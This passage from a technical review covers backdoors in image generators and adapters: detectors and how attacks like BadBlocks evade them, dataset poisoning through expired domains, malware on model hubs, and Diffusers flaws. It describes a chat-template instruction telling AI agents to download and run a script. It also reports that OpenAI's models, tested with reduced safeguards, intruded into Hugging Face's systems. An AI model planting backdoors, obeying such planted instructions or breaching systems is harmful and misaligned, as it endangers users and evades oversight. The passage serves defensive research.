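Attackers can also design backdoors to evade T2IShield. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) limited the backdoor to a small part of the denoising network, so that normal attention maps from the rest of the network diluted the abnormal ones. T2IShield's detection rate fell from 94–97% to 9–11%.

NaviT2I uses neuron activity to detect triggers in prompts. It runs the first denoising step with the full prompt, then repeats it with one word masked at a time. Masking a trigger often changes the activity much more than masking an ordinary word does. Longer prompts require more computation, but the total is low because NaviT2I never has to finish an image.

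Looking only at the first step is also NaviT2I's main weakness. *Backdoor Sentinel* found that the DreamBooth backdoor causes little disturbance in the early steps and more in the middle or later ones. NaviT2I's accuracy was 52.7% against the DreamBooth backdoor, compared with 91.4% against BadT2I with a one-character trigger.

*Backdoor Sentinel*'s own detector follows the whole process and doesn't need the weights. The company running the generator gives an auditor the network's noise estimates, and the auditor calculates how much they change between neighbouring steps. Triggered prompts tend to cause a sudden jump. The auditor flags a prompt if the change at any checked step exceeds

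τ_t = μ_t + k_t · σ_t

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation for 500 clean prompts. The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5 at steps where clean prompts vary widely to 6 where they vary little. Average accuracy over five attacks was 86.1%, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I, but it was only about 75% against EvilEdit and the DreamBooth backdoor.

### A model of normal generation

All of these detectors look for a particular sign of an attack, so a new attack that lacks the sign can escape them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, instead trained a detector only on ordinary prompts:

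1. Record summary figures for the attention maps, the latent and the noise estimate at every denoising step.
2. Train a small network to predict how these figures will change at the next step.
3. For a new prompt, average the prediction errors over windows of five steps and take the worst window.
4. Flag the prompt if this error is unusually large compared with the errors for ordinary prompts.

The comparison covered five detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. The table gives accuracy, so guessing would score about 50%. The STEDF detector comes from the same team as the STEDiff attack.

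| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | *Rickrolling the Artist* | STEDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| T2IShield | 84.8% | 85.3% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 94.8% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| STEDF | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 89.3% |
| Normal dynamics | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

Against BadT2I, the detector was 99.0% accurate when it combined attention maps, latents and noise estimates, compared with 63.5% using attention maps alone, 59.5% using latents alone and 58.7% using noise estimates alone. It also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoising network is a transformer, with 91.2% accuracy.

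The paper reports no separate false alarm rates or running times. Finding the trigger would be slow because the method tries several replacements, such as "the" or "of", for each word of a suspicious prompt and repeats the analysis each time. With nine replacement words, a 12-word prompt could need 108 extra runs.

A detector that learns only from ordinary prompts may miss a trigger that is itself ordinary. If the defender's sample contains the trigger, the detector learns to treat its effect as normal. The triggers in these tests included an invisible character, a Cyrillic letter and fixed phrases. The tests did not include SemBD, a backdoor that responds to the meaning of a scene.

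### Detectors that see only the images

UFID needs no access to the model's internals. It makes several slightly different versions of a prompt, generates an image from each and flags the prompt if the images are too similar. This makes it easy to catch a backdoor that always returns the same picture, but not one that turns dogs into cats, because the cat differs from image to image.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, compare the image with the instruction instead. For a prompt about a dog under an umbrella, the method works as follows:

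1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt: dog and umbrella.
2. A model that can read images lists the objects in the picture several times. BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists, for example cat, umbrella and tree.
3. The umbrella matches. The cat and the tree are unexpected, and the dog is missing.
4. BlackMirror removes matching objects such as the umbrella from the prompt at random and generates several new pictures.
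5. If the cat keeps appearing or the dog stays missing, it flags the prompt. A tree that appears only once doesn't count.

Similar checks run in parallel for added patches and styles. The repeated pictures are essential because the false alarm rate was 93% without them. The table gives averages over eight attack settings.

| Detector | Access needed | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
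| UFID | Images | 79.6% | 48.8% |
| BlackMirror | Images | 95.4% | 15.1% |
| T2IShield | Weights | 43.2% | 45.3% |
| NaviT2I | Weights | 84.8% | 9.3% |

UFID detected 83% of triggered prompts for VillanDiffusion, which returns a fixed image, with no false alarms. For the BadT2I attack that stamps a picture onto the output, it detected 84% but also flagged 60% of ordinary prompts, so a flag was only weak evidence that a prompt contained a trigger.

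*BlackMirror* reports false alarm rates below 5% in its text for the object-replacement attacks of BadT2I and EvilEdit, but its table gives 14.3% and 10.3%. The paper describes 200 prompts per test, half of them triggered. EvilEdit's rate, 10.34% to two decimal places, is impossible with 100 untriggered prompts but would fit three false alarms in 29. The samples were probably smaller than described, which would make the rates for individual attacks imprecise.

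BlackMirror can also mistake a clean model's bias for a backdoor. If the model nearly always gives chefs a white hat, the hat will still appear however the prompt is changed. BlackMirror is less likely to detect an altered detail that isn't an object or a style, such as a president who is always bald.

Both methods require a lot of computation. UFID typically generates four images, or 200 denoising steps, to judge one prompt. BlackMirror generates five images in addition to the original, then asks the image-reading model about an average of three suspicious details. In *Backdoor Sentinel*'s comparison, T2IShield needed the 50 steps of one ordinary image, while NaviT2I and *Backdoor Sentinel*'s own detector needed about seven or eight.

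### Scanning an adapter's vocabulary

A hub checking adapters before publishing them has no triggered prompt to examine, so *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tries every entry in the text encoder's vocabulary. Each training example that contains the trigger shifts the weights partly in the direction of the trigger's embedding. These shifts add up, so the adapter responds more strongly to the trigger than to unrelated words.

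TokenScanner puts each word or word fragment into four sentences, such as "a photo of {token}". If h is its embedding and ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the adapter's changes to the key and value matrices, its score is the median over sentences and layers of

‖ΔW_K h‖ · ‖ΔW_V h‖

The program then divides the sum of the five highest scores by the sum of the 20 highest. If all 20 are equal, the result is 0.25. If five words score 8 each and the next 15 score 2 each, the result is 40/70, or 0.57, which suggests that the adapter responds unusually strongly to a few words. For adapters that change the text encoder, the program also measures how far each word's embedding has moved. It flags an adapter that scores at or above the 90th percentile of a reference set of clean adapters.

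Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored adapters and 840 popular ones from public sites, which they treated as clean. Their method detected 96.6% of the backdoored adapters and flagged 11.0% of the popular ones. At least one word from the trigger ranked among the top five candidates for 99.4% of the backdoored adapters. A scan took 0.4 seconds for adapters that change only the denoising network and 3.4 seconds for those that also change the text encoder, excluding the time to load the model.

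The false alarm rate depends mainly on the threshold, because a cut-off at the 90th percentile flags about a tenth of clean adapters by design. At the 95th percentile, false alarms fell to 5.2% and detection to 84.3%. TokenScanner flagged none of the clean adapters trained with the same settings as most of the backdoored ones, which is good evidence that it responds to the backdoor and not to other features of the training.

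Even when Liu and Zhang gave NaviT2I prompts that already contained the right trigger, it detected only 73.1% of the backdoored adapters, with 26.1% false alarms. It detected 1.7% of adapters backdoored with the common-keyword version of the *Customization under Fire* attack, while TokenScanner detected 95.8%. An everyday trigger may not change neuron activity much, but the adapter's learned response to it can still be detected in the adapter itself.

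The method can fail when the response spreads over many words. On two newer generators, the trigger "pass=9071" raised the scores of more than 900 related vocabulary entries, so the top five no longer stood out. Comparing the top 1,000 with a larger group restored detection, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which number to use. A trigger such as SemBD's scene, which no single word activates, could cause a similar problem. The scan also can't distinguish a secret trigger from the advertised activation word of a legitimate adapter, so someone has to type the candidate words and look at the pictures.

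### Different results for the same detector

Several teams tested NaviT2I, and their results for the same attacks differ widely. The table gives AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%. Each range covers different versions of one attack.

| Attack | Li, Liu and colleagues | *Backdoor Sentinel* | Liu and Zhang |
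|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 95.5% | 74.8% | 73.4% |
| BadT2I | 96.9% | 85.8–95.4% | 90.1–91.0% |
| MasqLoRA | 91.8% | not tested | 80.6–98.1% |
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 89.1% | not tested | 99.1–100% |

Differences in the ordinary prompts may explain part of the gap. Li, Liu and colleagues took theirs from a collection written by users of image generators, while the other two teams used captions of everyday photographs. For EvilEdit, they also used a newer version of Stable Diffusion than the others. Their scores for T2IShield are also much higher than those in *Backdoor Sentinel*, with 85.3% accuracy against EvilEdit compared with about 50%. Their accuracy figures may therefore be too high for every detector they compared, but they evidently did not understate rival methods to favor their own.

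The detectors' ranking varies less between comparisons than their scores do. NaviT2I beat UFID and T2IShield on average in every comparison that included all three, and each team's new method beat NaviT2I on that team's main measure of detection. No independent team has yet compared the 2026 detectors with one another.

### Altering every prompt

A service can also change each prompt slightly before generating the image, to try to break a trigger without detecting it. Lin and colleagues describe four ways to do this but tested only one, replacing words with synonyms. The other three are translating the prompt into Spanish, replacing non-Latin look-alike letters with Latin ones, and randomly deleting, swapping or inserting characters.

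| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 45.0% |
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 96.8% | 100% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 83.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary prompts changed by less than half a point. The reduction for Textual Inversion is impressive for such a simple measure. Substituting synonyms should do little against a Cyrillic letter or an invisible character, since a program can change the surrounding words and leave the character in place. That doesn't explain why BadT2I's success rate doubled, and Lin and colleagues don't explain it either. Replacing look-alike letters would be a better defence against *Rickrolling the Artist*.

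An attacker who expects prompts to be altered can choose a trigger that still works afterward, such as the scene used in SemBD. A trigger based on sentence structure can also survive synonym replacement, though translation might break it. TokenScanner's results suggest that triggers can be somewhat robust even when the attacker doesn't design them to be, because most words and fragments close to a trigger also activated the backdoor.

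### Repairing a generator

A defender who knows the trigger can edit the model so that the trigger has no more effect than an empty string. T2IShield does this, and its paper reports that the repair disabled 99% of triggered prompts after the program had correctly located the trigger. In Lin and colleagues' results for the same repair, the success rate of all five object-replacing attacks falls to zero, but so does accuracy on ordinary prompts. These results are unusable because either the repair destroyed the models or the table contains an error.

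Erasing a trigger can also erase content the user wants. If EvilEdit makes a model generate a zebra for "beautiful dog", remapping that phrase to an empty string stops the model from generating the zebra but doesn't make it generate a dog again.

*Backdoor Sentinel* describes a repair that doesn't require the defender to find the trigger within the prompt:

1. Take one prompt that the detector has flagged, and have a language model write 100 longer versions that keep its original wording.
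2. Generate pictures for these prompts with the suspect model and with a clean reference model.
3. Train the suspect model to denoise the clean pictures correctly, and to treat them differently from the bad ones.
4. Apply this training only to the range of denoising steps where the detector found the disturbance.

The table shows averages over four attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID compares images for ordinary prompts with those of a clean model. REFACT and UCE are existing methods for editing a concept.

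| Repair | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 42.89 |
| REFACT | 48.5% | 43.02 |
| UCE | 23.2% | 90.21 |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | 1.5% | 42.40 |

The repair took only 50 training steps. Spreading the same number over the whole denoising process left an attack success rate of 29.7%, so focusing on the disturbed denoising steps helped.

The conditions favoured the repair, however, because the reference model was a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same version that the attackers had modified. A user with a clean copy could switch to it instead, unless the downloaded model had learned something valuable. The repair also needs a flagged prompt to start from, so it can't remove a backdoor that nobody has activated.

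### Generators that mark one class

Data-Chain Backdoor poses a different problem because the generator marks its pictures in response to an ordinary request such as "golf ball". A detector that compares triggered prompts with ordinary ones therefore has no difference to detect. The attention maps can be normal because the generator is drawing what the prompt describes. The pictures vary as much as any others, so UFID has no basis for flagging them, and they contain the golf ball that BlackMirror checks for. If the defender's sample of clean prompts includes golf balls, the marked pictures become part of the baseline for normal output.

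None of these detector studies tested Data-Chain. Liu and Zhang came closest by testing the attack from *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, which also ties a mark to one class. NaviT2I flagged 96.2% of the prompts that activated the backdoor, with 10.0% false alarms. A version of TokenScanner that checks individual prompts flagged all of them, with 2.6% false alarms, while two detectors based on attention maps flagged none.

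The high rates are encouraging, but that attack can make the generator draw the wrong object as well as the mark. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, it raised FID to 105, compared with 21 for BadT2I's stamp. A backdoor that adds a faint pattern to otherwise correct pictures changes the generator much less. The prompt version of TokenScanner also needs a clean base model for comparison, which doesn't exist if the attacker trained the generator from scratch.

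Averaging many generated images could reveal a pattern that checks of single images miss. Suppose a pattern shifts each pixel by 4 levels out of 255 in the same way in every image, while the pixels otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 60. In the average of 1,000 images, the ordinary variation shrinks to 60/√1000, or about 1.9 levels, while the pattern stays at 4. The defender would have to compare this average with one made from real photographs, because it would also show ordinary regularities, such as the grass that golf balls often lie on. The method would fail against COMBAT because its pattern differs from image to image.

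If a pattern emerges, the defender can test it directly by adding it to real photographs of things other than golf balls and counting how many the trained classifier labels "golf ball". Repeating the test with a classifier trained only on real photographs shows whether the pattern is misleading by itself. Searching the classifier for a backdoor without a candidate pattern is harder, and Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse both failed against Data-Chain in the tests described earlier.

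### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Most of these experiments used equal numbers of clean and backdoored examples. On a model hub, clean models are probably far more common, so even a low false alarm rate would produce many more false alerts than true ones.

In a hypothetical hub of 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag on average about 9.5 backdoored models and 500 clean ones. About one alert in 54 would be genuine. TokenScanner's default settings would give about 9.7 true alerts and 1,094 false ones, and its stricter threshold would give about 8.4 and 523.

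Such a detector can still be useful as a first step. Scanning 10,000 adapters at 3.4 seconds each takes less than ten hours, and TokenScanner's output suggests which words to test. Testing five words for each of the roughly 510 alerts in the first example would take about 2,550 prompts, which a hub could automate. If this second check also caught 95% of the bad models and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, about 9 true alerts and 25 false ones would remain. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, but both might wrongly flag a clean adapter with a very strong activation word.

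The problem is worse for detectors that check every prompt. In tests where half of the prompts contained triggers, about 85% of BlackMirror's alerts were correct on average. If only one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, BlackMirror would raise about 1,600 false alerts for each correct one, assuming the same average detection and false-alarm rates. A service that blocked every flagged prompt would refuse 15% of ordinary requests.

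## What has been observed on model hubs and in public datasets

No public report appears to document a backdoor in the weights of a publicly downloadable image generator or adapter. Researchers planted every weight backdoor described so far, nearly all of them on their own machines. But criminals use model hubs to spread malware, and researchers have shown that an outsider could replace images in well-known training datasets at little cost.

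### The closest case on a model hub

The closest thing to a real case is an experiment. *Customization under Fire* uploaded poisoned adapters to Civitai and to Liblib, a Chinese hub, and ran them in the sites' own image-generation services. Some adapters added a Nike logo to pictures, and others added text that lures viewers to a phishing site. Neither hub flagged the files. On Civitai, the attack worked on 85% to 100% of triggered prompts across ten adapters, with 100 images for each. Many hobbyists make new styles by merging adapters, and the hidden behaviour survived a chain of five merges with other adapters.

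In the paper's results for one of the Nike adapters on Civitai, the logo appeared in 8% to 24% of images from prompts without the trigger, depending on the sampler and after subtracting the clean adapter's rate. Users might well notice this, and it doesn't fit the paper's description of accidental activation as close to zero.

The team kept the poisoned files private and deleted them afterwards, so no stranger used them and the test didn't cover user complaints or later rescans by the hubs. In a separate pilot, harmless-looking variants of popular adapters drew more than 100 downloads within a day, which suggests that an unknown uploader can find an audience quickly. Both hubs acknowledged the team's report but gave no details of any plan to fix the problem.

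AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* states that backdoored models have already appeared in the wild. Its example is PoisonGPT, a language model rather than an image model. PoisonGPT's makers altered it to give false information and uploaded it to a public hub as a demonstration.

### Malware on the same hubs

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports the largest recent search of a hub, a scan for malicious files in all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Five were malicious, with 2,428 downloads between them. All five were language models in GGUF, a file format for running such models on a home computer.

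The attackers used the chat template, a small program in the model file that formats each conversation before the model processes it. Two of the files also contained a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer, placed after the end of the weights, which loading software never reads. Four days after the first upload, the attacker changed both templates so that the model began every reply with a command that would start the hidden program if a user pasted it into Windows PowerShell.

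In the other three models, the phrase "What is" in a user's message triggered an instruction in the template to download and run a script, aimed at any AI agent using the model. To a user, this would look much like a backdoor in the weights. But the trigger was in readable text, so a scanner could find it without running the model.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a check of 572,184 chat templates, which would not by itself catch malicious Python code, so five in 3.27 million is not the share of harmful models on Hugging Face. A campaign that began in September 2026 used such code. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026) reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small language models. If users allowed a repository's own code to run, it installed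 a program that mined cryptocurrency, and some versions gave the attacker remote access. The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads but contained no model, and Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many victims a malicious repository has. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) exposed a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool that installed password-stealing software. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but said the attackers may have inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy.

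*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes an incident closer to image generators, in which two malicious files were named as LoRA weights. One had the default name that the Diffusers library has used for adapters. The harm came from code in the files. Loading either one ran commands that collected information from the computer and contacted outside servers. The repository was called "test-lora-weights", so it may have been somebody's trial run.

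### Flaws in the Diffusers library

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for running image, video and audio generators. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes flaws in it that let an attacker's code in a model repository run on the computer of anyone who loaded the model. Some repositories legitimately need their own code, which Diffusers is supposed to run only with the user's permission. The library checked for such code before loading the model. If the loading step then picked up code that the check had missed, that code ran without permission.

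In one version of the attack, the repository contained a file that the check ignored. The generator still worked normally, so the user saw no sign of a problem. In another version, the attacker had to alter the repository between the two steps, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in the researchers' tests. An attacker could not time this for a particular victim, but repeated brief changes to a popular model would eventually catch someone.

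Zaban and Shani reported the first two flaws in March 2026. Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, on 30 April. The detailed account, published in July, mentions no attack that used the flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Diffusers CogView4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes an earlier flaw of the same kind, which an attacker could exploit with a malicious model file.

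The flaws could have made Briglia and colleagues' backdoor easier to spread, because an unpatched version of Diffusers might have run the backdoor's code without the user's permission.

In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating with reduced safeguards. An intruder with access to a hub's systems might be able to replace a trusted image generator's weights, and users would have little reason to suspect it. According to Zaban and Shani, Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models or datasets.

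### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

In these incidents, attackers uploaded harmful files to model hubs and people downloaded them. All the harm came from code, hidden programs or text instructions, so the incidents don't show that anyone has used the same route to spread a backdoor in a generator's weights.

Malware also leaves traces that a backdoor in the weights does not. It opens network connections, adds files and uses the processor, and a scanner can look for the code itself. The scanner described in JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* identifies a file's format, looks for embedded code and checks whether that code is malicious. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* calls backdoors in the weights nearly impossible to find through conventional scanning. Detectors that examine the weights, such as TokenScanner, have worked well in the laboratory, but hubs don't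 appear to use them. According to *Customization under Fire*, Civitai and Liblib check preview images and look for duplicate uploads, but do not inspect weights.

Without such a detector, a backdoor would be discovered only if someone entered the trigger, noticed the result, suspected tampering and published the finding. Generators make so many odd pictures even without a backdoor that a user who gets an unwanted logo will probably try again. Liu and Zhang's test of TokenScanner could not reveal a real backdoor either, because whenever it flagged a popular public adapter, they counted that as a false alarm.

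The lack of reports is stronger evidence that backdoors are rare if they are likely to be discovered. Suppose that each backdoored adapter on a hub had an independent 5% chance of leading to a public report. With 100 such adapters, the chance of no report at all would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With 20, it would be 36%. If each adapter's chance were 1% instead, the chance of no report from 100 adapters would be 37%. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that hubs don't contain hundreds of conspicuous backdoors, but they could easily contain a few well-hidden ones.

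It is also possible that attackers have not bothered to backdoor image generators. Pluto Security estimated that the cryptocurrency campaign had earned its operator about $5,000 without having to train a model. An attacker with a backdoored image generator would still need a way to profit from the images.

### The cost of poisoning a web-scale dataset

Some image datasets list only web addresses, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures it hosted. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of each dataset an attacker could control this way. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or about 41,000.

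The table shows what $1,000 would have bought. The team counted downloads by buying six expired domains per dataset and recording which computers requested nearly all the listed pictures hosted there. The shares and download counts are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed | Share for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 | 7 |
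| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 0.61% | 610 | 7 |

Older datasets generally contained more expired domains, so the shares may have grown since then. Dataset makers often filter pictures when they compile a list, for example by how well each one fits its caption. A replacement picture doesn't go through that filter unless the user filters again after downloading.

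Carlini and colleagues also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. By replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the data, they made a CLIP model assign one chosen picture to the wrong class in 60% of cases. In a second test with the same number of replacements, they made Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90% of attempts.

Neither test involved training an image generator. In the copying and logo experiments described earlier, success rates were low even with 0.2% to 1% of the training data poisoned. Those experiments fine-tuned existing models on small datasets, so their results don't directly apply to large-scale training, but nothing in them suggests that poisoning 0.01% would be enough.

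Captions are a further obstacle because the buyer of a domain can't change them. Naseh and colleagues used 400 biased pictures for the trigger words "Chinese" and "eating". If the purchased pictures had the same mix of captions as the whole dataset, an attacker who spent $1,000 on domains in LAION-400M would control only about one picture whose caption contains both words. The attacker could get more matching pictures by choosing domains according to their captions or by using a common trigger word such as "dog".

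To check whether anyone had already carried out such an attack, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. In CC-3M, the only genuine match belonged to a domain speculator who served advertisements. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with altered pictures and found nothing malicious. This is better evidence than a lack of reports, because they knew what to look for. But the LAION search ended in August 2022 and covered only one way of poisoning a dataset.

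### What dataset makers have changed

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the makers of six datasets, including CC-3M and four LAION collections, published a cryptographic hash for each picture. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. When a user turns the check on, the program rejects any picture that someone has replaced since the dataset maker recorded its hash.

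The check also rejects many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures, which changes the hash. A user who runs the check would therefore lose two-thirds of the dataset, which is a strong incentive to leave it off. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) raises the same objection to hashes for LAION. Three large datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper, had no hashes.

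Hashes also offer no protection when an attacker publishes poisoned pictures on new pages and the dataset maker collects them from there.

### Artists who poison their own pictures

After Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, artists on the portfolio site ArtStation uploaded pictures containing the words "NoAI". *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* describes this as an attempt to taint the data for future generators, and as evidence that targeted poisoning is no longer just an academic idea. The uploads show that people are willing to try, but not that they succeeded, and a developer could easily filter out pictures with such an obvious mark.

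Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released for artists in January 2024, alters a picture so slightly that people barely notice. A generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to associate a word such as "dog" with the wrong thing, so any ordinary request for a dog can produce the wrong image. Artists do not need to hide the damage behind a secret trigger because the aim is to make unauthorised training costly.

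*Customization under Fire* tested Nightshade as an alternative way to poison an adapter, using ten poisoned pictures among 50. The Nike logo appeared in 6.0% of images, compared with 4.0% for clean adapters and 97.2% for the paper's own attack. This is a poor test of Nightshade's intended use, because artists want to damage a word's meaning in a large model, not plant a logo in a small adapter. To find out whether Nightshade has harmed a deployed generator, the generator's developer would have to compare it with a version trained without the altered pictures. A few bad images of dogs would not be enough evidence, because clean models produce those too.

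### How many people are exposed

People make and share adapters in large numbers. Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs a month, according to a case study by the cloud company Runpod cited in *Customization under Fire*. On Liblib, users uploaded 261 new adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone in one month of 2025. Zaban and Shani put downloads of the Diffusers library at about seven million a month, though many of these are probably automatic installations on servers.

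These figures show that many people could come across a poisoned adapter. They are much less useful for estimating the risk to classifiers, which depends on how many developers train on images from a stranger's generator. A hobbyist who downloads an adapter to draw cartoon characters counts as a download but will probably never train a classifier. A survey of where developers get their training images, and which generators made them, would be far more informative.

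### Checking a model's origin

Official lists of threats now include backdoored models. AISLE notes that NIST, the US standards agency, covers them in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. OWASP, a software-security organisation, lists supply-chain weaknesses and model poisoning among its top ten risks for applications built on language models. Düzgün also mapped the Hugging Face malware to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. These lists help companies name the threat, but companies still need a way to check the files they download.

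Zaban and Shani recommend updating Diffusers and fixing each download to a specific repository revision, so that later changes don't reach the user unnoticed. In the November malware case, fixing downloads to an earlier revision would have kept out the altered chat template, but the files would still have contained the hidden program. A fixed revision or a matching hash shows only that the user has the file the uploader published. This is valuable for a generator from a company the user already trusts, but gives almost no assurance about an adapter from an unknown account, since the uploader may be the attacker.

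*Customization under Fire* recommends that hubs scan weights, test models in isolation for unusual behaviour and record which adapters went into each merged model. These records would be useful even without a reliable detector, because if someone discovered a poisoned adapter, the hub could find and withdraw every model built from it.
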